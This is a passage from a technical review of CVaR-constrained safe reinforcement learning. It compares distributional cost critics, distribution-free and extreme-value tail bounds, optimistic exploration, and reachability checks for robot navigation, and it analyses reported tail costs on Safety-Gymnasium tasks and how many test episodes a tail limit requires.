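The network can instead output a probability for each level on a fixed grid of costs, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. To build a training target, the algorithm takes the next state's grid, multiplies each level by $\gamma$, adds $c$, and splits the probability of any level that falls between two bins across those bins. To compute CVaR, it adds up probability from the top bin downwards until it reaches $\alpha$, then averages those levels. For the slippery route this gives the correct 100. But someone has to choose the top bin in advance, and any higher cost is counted as the top bin, which cuts off the upper tail, the part of the distribution most important for CVaR.

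Quantile regression fixes the probabilities and learns the costs. A network with $M$ outputs learns $M$ quantiles, each standing for an equal share of outcomes. To learn the quantile at level $u$, training penalises an estimate $q$ against a target $y$ by

$$\ell_u(q,y) = \begin{cases} u\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-u)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

At $u = 0.95$, an estimate that is too low is penalized 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. On the slippery route, an estimate of 0 has an average penalty of $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 9.5$ and an estimate of 100 has one of $0.9 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$, so the network learns to output 100. At $u = 0.85$ the penalties are 8.5 and 13.5, so it learns to output 0. With ten outputs at levels 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, nine end at 0 and one at 100. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average of the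 top tenth of the outputs, which here is the single output of 100.

The targets $y$ are themselves estimates, $c + \gamma q_j(s',a')$ for each quantile $q_j$ of the next state. Most versions also round off the penalty near zero to keep updates smooth. Quantiles learned separately can be in the wrong order, with the 80% quantile above the 90% one. The critic in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* prevents this by computing each quantile as the one below it plus a positive increment.

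A network with a fixed number of outputs can be too coarse in the tail. With 32 outputs, for example, each covers about 3% of outcomes, which is too coarse for $\alpha = 0.01$. An implicit quantile network instead takes the level $u$ as an extra input and returns the quantile at that level. Training uses random values of $u$, and averaging the network's outputs at random levels between $1-\alpha$ and 1 estimates CVaR. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, gave WCSAC a critic of this kind and compared it with the Gaussian one. Both kept the agent safe when costs were roughly Gaussian. The quantile critic did better when they were not, and it made the agent more conservative.

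A finer critic still has to be accurate in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that if the root mean square error over all quantiles is $\delta$, the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. This bound is $1.4\,\delta$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $10\,\delta$ at $\alpha = 0.01$. In principle, tightening the limit by this amount would ensure that the agent meets it. The paper doesn't do this because $\delta$ depends on the unknown true distribution. It argues that $\delta$ was small because the critic's training loss fell quickly, but this is weak evidence, since the loss measures agreement with the critic's own targets. In Park and colleagues' combination lock, learners that fitted their targets equally well had very different errors in their value estimates.

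Keswani and colleagues tested their agent on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was within the limit on all ten tasks, while WCSAC with an implicit quantile critic met the limit on nine. On four tasks, the new agent also earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. They trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ but report only average costs for these tasks, so the results don't show whether the agent met the tail limit. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cost critic, because the new agent uses several reward critics with random noise in their updates. They left this noise out of the cost critic because it made that critic unstable. Every method ended above the limit in a driving simulator, where the limit on cost from collisions and leaving the road was much stricter, at 0.1 per episode.

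McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained WCSAC with an implicit quantile critic to keep CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ within 10. Measured CVaR exceeded that limit, reaching 14.3 on a task of driving to a goal and 25.8 on a task of pressing buttons. When they replaced the average of the upper quantiles with the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression and searched for its threshold separately, CVaR fell to 9.0 and 13.0. They suspect that the original penalty is hard to optimise because it isn't a plain average.

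### The worst distribution with a given mean and variance

A mean and a variance are much easier to learn than a tail. They can even come from a quantile critic: *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) averages the quantiles to get the mean, and their squares to get the second moment. The mistake in the Gaussian critic is to assume a shape. Cantelli's inequality assumes none. For any $x > 0$ and any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

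$$\Pr(C \ge \mu + x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}.$$

Setting $x = K - \mu$ and requiring the right side to be at most $\alpha$ gives the condition

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \le K .$$

The left side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have. For the slippery route it is $10 + 30 \times 3 = 100$, which equals the true CVaR because a cost that takes one of two values in these proportions reaches that maximum.

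For less extreme distributions, the bound is too high. The table gives the number of standard deviations that each formula adds to the mean.

| $\alpha$ | Gaussian formula | Distribution-free bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

If a policy's cost is close to Gaussian, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.02$ is about 22. That is within a limit of 25, but the bound is 45, so a check that uses the bound rejects the policy.

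Canary, the method of Tangri and Calliess, enforces this condition. It needs the average of $C^2$ over episodes, and ordinary algorithms work with costs that add up step by step. If $y_t$ is the cost incurred before step $t$, then without discounting

$$C^2 = \sum_t \bigl(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t c_t\bigr).$$

If an agent incurs costs of 3 and then 4, the square of its total cost is $7^2 = 9 + (16 + 24) = 49$, with the first step contributing 9 and the second 40. Each step's contribution can serve as a second cost signal, provided that the agent's state includes $y_t$, the cost accumulated before that step. Canary then limits the size of each policy update. If no update within that size meets the safety condition, Canary first brings the mean cost under the limit and then reduces the variance.

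Results from late in training show how much caution this adds. On the battery and navigation tasks, every run broke the Cantelli condition on average over the second half of training, yet in nearly all of them no more than the intended 2% of episodes exceeded the limit. The gap between the inequality and the actual distribution kept them safe. On the icy grid, Tangri and Calliess varied the permitted share of episodes over the limit, and the actual share settled at between a quarter and a half of the permitted one. They also prove a bound on how far one update can break the condition, but it grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and their experiments used undiscounted costs.

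The same experiments tested the Gaussian assumption. On the battery task, the limit was typically about six standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian predicts roughly one bad episode in a billion at that distance, but the true rate was about two million times higher.

### Tails smaller than the data

When $\alpha$ is 0.001, even a thousand episodes hold too little of the tail for a critic to learn from. Extreme value theory extrapolates from episodes that are bad but less rare. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold $h$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

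$$\Pr(C - h > x \mid C > h) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ and the shape $\xi$ come from fitting the observed excesses. If $n_h$ of $n$ episodes exceed $h$, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha \approx h + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha n}{n_h}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \beta - \xi h}{1-\xi},$$

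with the second formula valid for $\xi < 1$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 20, and the fit gives $\beta = 10$ and $\xi = 0.2$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, VaR is about 96 and CVaR about 127. If the fit had given $\xi = 0.4$, they would be about 153 and 258. A hundred excesses do not pin down $\xi$ very precisely, so the estimate depends heavily on a number that the data only roughly determine.

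Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train policies under a VaR limit, using an extreme quantile estimated in this way. They set the threshold at the mean cost. This is rather low, since the theorem applies to high thresholds, but it leaves more excesses to fit. They also reweight episodes from earlier policies to get more excesses, and the agent replays episodes with extreme rewards or costs more often.

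They prove that the fitted quantile has lower variance than a quantile estimated by quantile regression from the same number of samples. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because only the episodes above the threshold count as samples for the fit.

On Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the agent's cost fell below the limit of 25 early and stayed there, and its rewards were close to those of a standard method that limits mean cost. Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violation, but their curves show average costs, so single episodes may well have exceeded the limit. Ten samples per fit were enough on one task, but another needed about 20.

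They note that the fit can fail when extreme and ordinary costs are close together. The fit would also not work for the slippery route, where every bad crossing costs exactly 100, so there is no smooth tail to extend.

### From one state to the whole episode

All the critics above predict cost from some state onwards, usually with discounting. The limit $K$ applies to the undiscounted cost of the whole episode, which can differ greatly from the predicted cost.

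Yang and colleagues require the CVaR of the discounted future cost to stay within a discounted version of the limit at every step. If cost builds up evenly over 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot's route instead crosses slippery floor for 300 steps from step 500, at a cost of 1 per step, the discounted cost at the start is about 0.6, well within 2.5. It is about 95 when the robot reaches the slippery floor, but by then the robot may have no other route.

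Applying the limit at every step also leaves out the cost already incurred. Even without discounting, a robot that had accumulated a cost of 20 under a limit of 25 would be allowed another 25 from the next doorway on.

Keswani and colleagues partly correct for this. Their critic discounts at 0.99, but they update the Lagrange multiplier with the measured CVaR of the undiscounted costs of recent episodes. If the critic underestimates the tail, the multiplier keeps rising until the measured costs come down. This corrects the overall weight on cost, but the critic still attributes almost none of a late cost to an early choice of route. Tangri and Calliess avoid the mismatch in their experiments by leaving costs undiscounted and including the cost so far in the state.

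### Exploring under a tail penalty

A tail penalty can also stop the agent from finding a safe route. McCarthy and colleagues show this in a small maze with two ways to the goal. The short way usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard beforehand. The long way always costs 4. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short way has a mean cost of 4.7, which is within the limit of 5. But its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 20, so the agent should take the long way.

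WCSAC found the long way in only six of ten training runs. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, it did so in three. In the failed runs, the agent got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long way, and a policy that avoids a route collects no data to correct the estimate.

Their remedy, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), separates two kinds of uncertainty. The spread of quantiles within one critic describes chance in the environment, such as the guard. Disagreement between several critics, trained on the same data from different starting weights, reflects a lack of data. ORAC applies optimism only to the second kind. It lowers each cost quantile by a multiple of the critics' disagreement and computes CVaR from the lowered quantiles. It also raises the estimated reward where the reward critics disagree. It then shifts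 the action towards higher reward and lower tail cost under these optimistic estimates. The maximum size of this shift shrinks to zero over training.

These optimistic estimates affect only which actions the agent tries. The agent still trains its policy on the ordinary tail penalty, so if a promising route turns out to be dangerous, the new data increase that route's penalty.

In the maze, ORAC found the long way in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight with the 10% guard. McCarthy and colleagues helped it by putting a small bonus in a corner on the long way to encourage visits. On the goal and button tasks, both methods used the Rockafellar–Uryasev version of the penalty. The limit was 10, and the table gives averages over ten training runs. CVaR is computed at the $\alpha$ used in training, or at 0.5 for SAC with a mean limit.

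| Method | Goal: reward | Goal: CVaR | Buttons: reward | Buttons: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a mean limit | 35.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the tail penalty cut the tail cost by more than half and reduced reward only slightly. Optimism mattered much less here than in the maze, and every gap between ORAC and WCSAC was smaller than the spread between runs. ORAC was also sensitive to its settings. Halving its optimism about cost raised CVaR on the button task from 9.6 to 14.3.

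The difference was clearer in a simulated building with random power cuts, where the agent had to limit temperature violations at $\alpha = 0.05$. Both methods had a CVaR of about 700, within the limit of 720, but ORAC's average reward was higher, at −1,299 against −1,418 for WCSAC. ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, when the agent deliberately tries actions it knows little about.

### Checking a finished policy

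A critic's estimate is statistical and concerns the conditions of training. The robot navigation study also checks the finished network. Its training method, VIA, uses a quantile critic and gives the policy an extra input, a running budget that falls as cost builds up. The robot crosses a 10-metre-square arena with eight obstacles and incurs a cost of 1 for each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. Coming closer than 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. The researchers set a limit of 10 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

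The check tests whether the robot could collide if the policy's observations were slightly wrong. A tool called POLAR takes a state, lets every input vary by up to 0.01, and computes intervals guaranteed to contain the network's two outputs, forward speed and turning speed. The check then takes the two ends and the middle of each interval, which gives nine combinations, and simulates the robot's motion for each over one control step. The state passes if none of the nine leads to a collision.

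Only the intervals have a formal guarantee. The collision test samples nine of infinitely many actions, relies on a simplified model of the robot's motion, and checks one step ahead. The method also needs small networks, with 26 units in each hidden layer here, and takes about 2.5 seconds per state.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (TD3) | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
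| Mean limit (RCPO) | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC, Gaussian critic | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had the fewest collisions and the highest pass rate, although RCPO had a lower average cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* concludes that policies trained with CVaR limits keep larger safety margins, but the table doesn't support this as a general claim. TD3 had the second-highest pass rate, above the other two CVaR methods, even though it had no limit and collided in 15% of episodes. A smaller tail did reduce VIA's collisions, from 12% at $\alpha = 0.9$ to 10% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.1.

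VIA also probably does not enforce its stated CVaR limit. Its multiplier rises when the mean episode cost plus the estimated VaR exceeds the limit, but that sum is not CVaR. If a robot incurs a cost of 100 in one crossing out of ten, the mean is 10 and the VaR estimate can settle just above 0. The sum would roughly equal the limit of 10, so the multiplier would barely move even though the CVaR is 100. The results include average costs but no measured CVaR. The critic also discounts future costs. The researchers call the effect mild, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost at the end of a 300-step episode has about a twentieth of the weight of an equal cost at the start.

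In 500 trials on a real robot, VIA reached the goal 90% of the time and collided in 8%, compared with 1.7% in simulation. Although collisions rose almost fivefold, the share of states that passed the check barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The researchers take the stable pass rate as a sign that the safety margins carried over to the real robot, but it did not reflect the rise in collisions, perhaps because the check does not test for motor delays or errors that build up over several steps.

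## How costly the worst episodes of flat agents are

Most published results on safe reinforcement learning give an agent's average episode cost, which doesn't show how bad its worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming measured this for a range of flat agents on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained nearly all of them for a million steps, then ran each finished agent for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and compared the result with a limit of 25. With 100 episodes, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average of the ten largest episode costs. In these tests the agents always took their policy's mean action, without the randomness used to explore in training.

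### Agents with a limit on the mean

The first test covered five standard algorithms that limit mean cost. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to a general-purpose algorithm (SAC, PPO, or PPO's predecessor TRPO). CPO (constrained policy optimization) searches for the best small update that keeps the estimated cost within the limit, and FOCOPS approximates this approach with less computation.

In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards, and a new goal appears each time it arrives. PointGoal2 has more hazards, and in PointButton1 the robot must press buttons. The last column of the table shows CVaR divided by the mean cost.

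| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | Tail-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 2.4 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 2.3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 2.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 4.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 7.3 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 4.0 |
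| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 2.9 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 4.5 |

Tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine rows, the mean cost also exceeds the limit, so reporting the average would have revealed the violation. CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 is within the limit, but its ten worst episodes average 139 and account for almost three quarters of its total cost. The other ninety average less than 6. CPO also earned very little reward on this task.

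The tail-to-mean ratio at $\alpha = 0.1$ cannot exceed 10, because the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the cost. Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of 10.2 for a later agent on PointPush1, a box-pushing task, with a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. The excess over 10 must be due to rounding, and practically all of the agent's cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. A low ratio does not show that an agent is safe. On one of the locomotion tasks below, SAC-Lagrangian had a ratio of only 1.9 because its mean cost was already 308.

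The worst episodes probably result from difficult layouts rather than chance events during an episode. Safety-Gymnasium runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo, whose dynamics are deterministic, as Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) note in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. The tested policies were deterministic too. Episodes differ mainly in their layout, which the task draws afresh each time, so the worst tenth of episodes is roughly the tenth of layouts that the agent handles worst.

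### Stronger constraints on hazard navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs, each with one random seed. Twenty-nine runs were on PointGoal1 and nine were on PointButton1.

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether the agent will enter a hazard later. In its simplest form, the agent maximises reward where the critic predicts no violation, and elsewhere only tries to avoid one.
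- Budget as state (4 runs) tells the agent what fraction of the limit it has left, and replaces its reward with a penalty once it has overspent.
- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) rises and falls with the tail of the ten most recent training episodes instead of their mean. The tail is either CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- A quantile-CVaR critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy pays a penalty on the upper ones.

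None of the 17 policies given the full 100-episode test on PointGoal1 was tail-safe, including one trained without any constraint. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, Tetteh and Fleming report a CVaR of 200 to 420 from training logs, with return near zero at every setting.

They suggest that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on cost also discourages progress. This may explain the lost reward but not the remaining cost, because a robot that starts clear of the hazards could get a return of zero at no cost by standing still. These policies lost reward without becoming safe, which looks more like failed training than an unavoidable trade-off. The remaining cost may come from the robot drifting into a hazard and staying there, which adds cost at every step. This is consistent with their plots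 of cost over time for another agent, where cost built up over long stretches of the worst navigation episodes.

Noise in the small tail probably also contributed, because with ten recent episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR used to update the multiplier is the cost of a single episode.

### Speed limits are easier

The third test used an agent that Tetteh and Fleming call OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), a variant of McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic explorer, ORAC. Three critics each predict 16 quantiles of future cost, and training penalizes the policy based on the average of the top four, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$. A quarter of each training batch comes from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost.

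OQ-SAC keeps the multiplier fixed throughout training, at a value chosen for each task, so training doesn't use the limit of 25. Whether a policy meets the limit depends on the value chosen. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier after a trial run with an adjustable one gave a final return of −628, compared with 2,656 for the fixed version.

Four of the tasks involve navigation. In the other four, a simulated body runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds a speed limit. Each cost entry below shows the mean followed by the CVaR, both averaged over three runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

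| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 / 0 | 3,255 | 308 / 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 / 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 / 358 | −0.2 | 55 / 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 / 397 | −2.6 | 45 / 245 |
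| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 / 468 | −0.3 | 49 / 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 / 204 | 0.0 | 8 / 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a CVaR of 28.3. OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were never tail-safe on the navigation tasks.

OQ-SAC's tail penalty and optimistic exploration contributed little to the success on locomotion. Tetteh and Fleming removed them one at a time on HalfCheetah and Hopper. One version penalised the mean of the predicted costs instead of their tail, and the other explored without optimism. Both were tail-safe in every run, and their returns on Hopper were 1,246 and 1,162, against 877 for the full agent. SAC-Lagrangian, which has no tail penalty, was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d. It also became tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when trained towards stricter mean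 limits of 10 and 5, although these were single runs.

A tail penalty wasn't enough either. WCSAC with a Gaussian critic met the tail-risk limit on HalfCheetah with a return of 2,756. On Hopper it exceeded the limit, with a CVaR of 180, and on Ant it met the limit but its return was −683.

A speed limit is easy to obey because the agent controls its speed at every step, and staying a little below the limit works in every episode. This gives up little reward on HalfCheetah, where several of the seven multiplier settings were tail-safe with returns near 2,900. Avoiding hazards is harder because the robot has to find a different safe path in every layout.

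### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail can be controlled on tasks where the agent often produces episodes that are both safe and high in reward. They ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes. All of the HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes were within the limit, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes got almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes got high reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

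Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy with a CVaR of at most 25 must keep at least 90% of its episodes within 25. Any tail-safe policy with a good return therefore has frequent safe episodes, most of which must usually be good. The frequency could predict something only if it came from another source, such as an agent trained without a limit. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association, not a condition for control.

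They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail grows steadily with the number of hazards if the two-hazard run is left out. That run probably failed, since the agent never learned the task with two hazards but did with four and eight. With only one run per row, there is no way to tell how many of the other differences are also due to chance. The two-hazard run still shows how counting safe episodes can mislead. It kept 94 of 100 episodes within the limit, but the other six must have averaged at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.

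The test also used a mild penalty multiplier of 0.06 in every run, so the agent gave up only 0.06 units of reward to avoid one unit of predicted tail cost. A heavier penalty might have brought the one-hazard agent within the limit, since its CVaR was only 41. At eight hazards, a third of the episodes stayed within the limit and earned as much as the rest, so many layouts have a safe and rewarding route.

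At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that this difference could be due to the way costs arise or to something else that separates the two groups of tasks.

### More training

A million steps is not much for these tasks. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on PointGoal1 for ten million steps with the same limit of 25. Its method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. The agent learns to earn reward while the two are close, but learns only to reduce cost when they diverge.

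In the last fifth of training, SteinGate kept 99% of episodes within the limit, with an average return of 9.8 in those episodes. CPO kept only 26% within the limit, with a return of 19.2. The extreme-value method of Gao and colleagues also kept 99% within the limit, but its return was only 3.7, far below CPO's. Gao and colleagues had found the two methods' returns comparable.

SteinGate shows that an agent can do some useful work on PointGoal1 while rarely exceeding the cost limit. We can't tell whether the agent is tail-safe, because the paper counts every cost above the limit as equal to the limit, so an episode with a cost of 26 looks the same as one with a cost of 900. About 1.3% of the agent's episodes exceeded the limit. If each had a cost of 100, they would add 13 to CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and if each had a cost of 500, they would add 65.

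The same experiments included PointCircle1, a navigation task with a different kind of cost. The robot earns reward for driving in a circle and incurs cost for leaving a marked region. SteinGate kept 99% of episodes within the limit and earned 46.2 in them, while CPO kept 78% within the limit and earned 47.2. Navigation itself may therefore not be the obstacle, since in this task, as in those with a speed limit, one way of moving is safe in every episode.

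More training did not solve PointGoal2. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained eleven methods for 20 million steps with a cost limit of zero. Their own method requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction and improves reward within that constraint.

| Method | Reward | Episodes with zero cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 18 |
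| CPO | −1.5 | 86% | 9.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 34% | 88 |

Wagner and colleagues did not measure CVaR, but these numbers give a lower bound on it. SB-TRPO had a mean cost of 18, all of it from 32% of episodes, so those episodes averaged about 56. The worst tenth of all episodes must average at least as much. The same calculation gives at least 66 for CPO and more than 56 for each of the other methods. All eleven methods were therefore far from tail-safe at a limit of 25, even though they had twenty times as much training as Tetteh and Fleming's agents and aimed for zero cost.

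### How many test episodes a tail limit needs

Tetteh and Fleming's CVaR figures each rest on ten tail episodes per trained policy. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give bounds that show what such a test can establish. Let $n$ be the number of test episodes, $\delta$ the accepted chance of error, $b$ the highest possible episode cost and $\hat C_a$ the average of the worst fraction $a$ of the test episodes. With

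$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

each of the following inequalities holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ \ge\ \Bigl(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Bigr)\hat C_{\alpha+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,\hat C_{\varepsilon},$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Bigr)\hat C_{\alpha-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\, b .$$

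The number $\varepsilon$ is a margin for how far the test can misjudge the share of episodes below any given cost. The upper bound allows for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes that have the highest possible cost but happened not to occur in the test. The lower bound ignores the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test and averages the next $\alpha$. (The first formula requires $\alpha + \varepsilon < 1$ and the second $\varepsilon < \alpha$.)

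With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.122, so the lower bound is roughly the average of the 13th to 22nd worst episodes. This bound confirms many of the unsafe verdicts. In the runs with four, eight and sixteen hazards, more than a third of the episodes were over the limit, so the 13th to 22nd worst were too. The one-hazard run had only about ten episodes over the limit, so the bound does not rule out a true CVaR within the limit of 25.

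Verdicts that an agent is safe are much weaker. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a margin of 0.122 is larger than the tail, so the upper bound is the highest possible cost. Vincent and colleagues, who give an equivalent bound for testing robots, state the minimum number of episodes needed to get a lower upper bound, which is 150 here. They also explain that every such bound needs a known maximum cost, because without one, a very rare episode could have a high enough cost to raise CVaR to any level, and no finite test could rule that out.

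With one speed limit and 1,000 steps, the maximum cost of an episode is 1,000. Even if every test episode had zero cost, the upper bound would be $1000\,\varepsilon/\alpha$, and it would take about 240,000 episodes to bring this down to 25. A bound by Vincent and colleagues on the probability of failure is much tighter in this special case. If none of $n$ episodes has any cost, the true share of episodes with a cost is at most $1-\delta^{1/n}$, which is 2.95% for 100 episodes. If every episode in that 2.95% had a cost of 1,000, CVaR would be 295.

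One hundred flawless episodes on HalfCheetah can guarantee nothing stronger than that. A guarantee of 25 needs about 1,200 flawless episodes, or 1.2 million steps, slightly more than most of Tetteh and Fleming's agents were trained for.

These figures assume the worst about episodes that the test did not contain. A rougher calculation assumes an ordinary tail. Suppose one episode in ten has a cost above 10, and the excess over 10 is exponentially distributed with a mean of 15, so that the true CVaR is 25. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives CVaR as the average of $10 + 10\max(0, C-10)$. This quantity has a standard deviation of about 65 across episodes, so with 100 episodes the standard error is 6.5 and estimates would mostly fall between 12 and 38. Getting within 5 of the true value with 95% confidence would take about 650 episodes.

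A useful test of a policy near the limit therefore needs several hundred episodes, and over a thousand if rare disasters are possible. A hundred episodes are enough to detect a policy whose tail cost is many times the limit, as on the navigation tasks, unless that cost is concentrated in very few episodes. For example, if a robot gets stuck in a hazard for 1,000 steps in 1% of episodes, its CVaR is at least 100, but 37% of 100-episode tests would include no such episode.

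Choosing among policies adds to the uncertainty. Vincent and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if a designer tests several policies and keeps the best, unless the bound allows for the number tested. Tetteh and Fleming chose this way when they trained agents towards mean limits of 25, 10 and 5 and reported the tail-safe one with the highest return. Test episodes, however many, also don't show how often training will produce a safe policy. If three training runs out of three are safe, the same bound on failures still allows a true failure rate of up to 63%.

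### Short trips among hazards

All of these agents were flat, so the results show how hard the problem is but not whether dividing the task would make it easier. In PointGoal1, the robot travels to one goal after another, with a new goal appearing as soon as it arrives. The high returns show that several agents had learned to make these trips, but their tails were still more than four times the limit. The lower level of a hierarchical agent has a similar task, reaching a nearby subgoal among hazards, so it could exceed the limit too.

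The upper level of a hierarchy can choose the trips, which these agents could not do. If the worst episodes come mostly from difficult layouts, a planner that detects a high-cost stretch in advance could route the robot around it. Tetteh and Fleming did not test such a planner.

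## Why a tail limit is hard to divide over time and among subtasks

An upper level that chooses trips has to judge each one by its effect on the cost of the whole episode. Under a limit on mean cost, it can add up the trips' average costs. CVaR does not add up this way across steps or subtasks.

### Why the same route looks different later

With mean cost, the value of a state is the expected cost of the next step plus the value of the state that follows:

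$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c + V(s')\bigr].$$

An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end of the task and pick the best action in each state, without knowing how the agent got there. Most reinforcement learning depends on this recursion, called the Bellman equation.

CVaR has no such recursion with a fixed $\alpha$. In the earlier doorway example, the slippery route costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, and the detour always costs 12. Suppose the robot reaches this doorway in only one crossing out of ten, and the other nine cost nothing.

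| | From the start | From the doorway |
|---|---|---|
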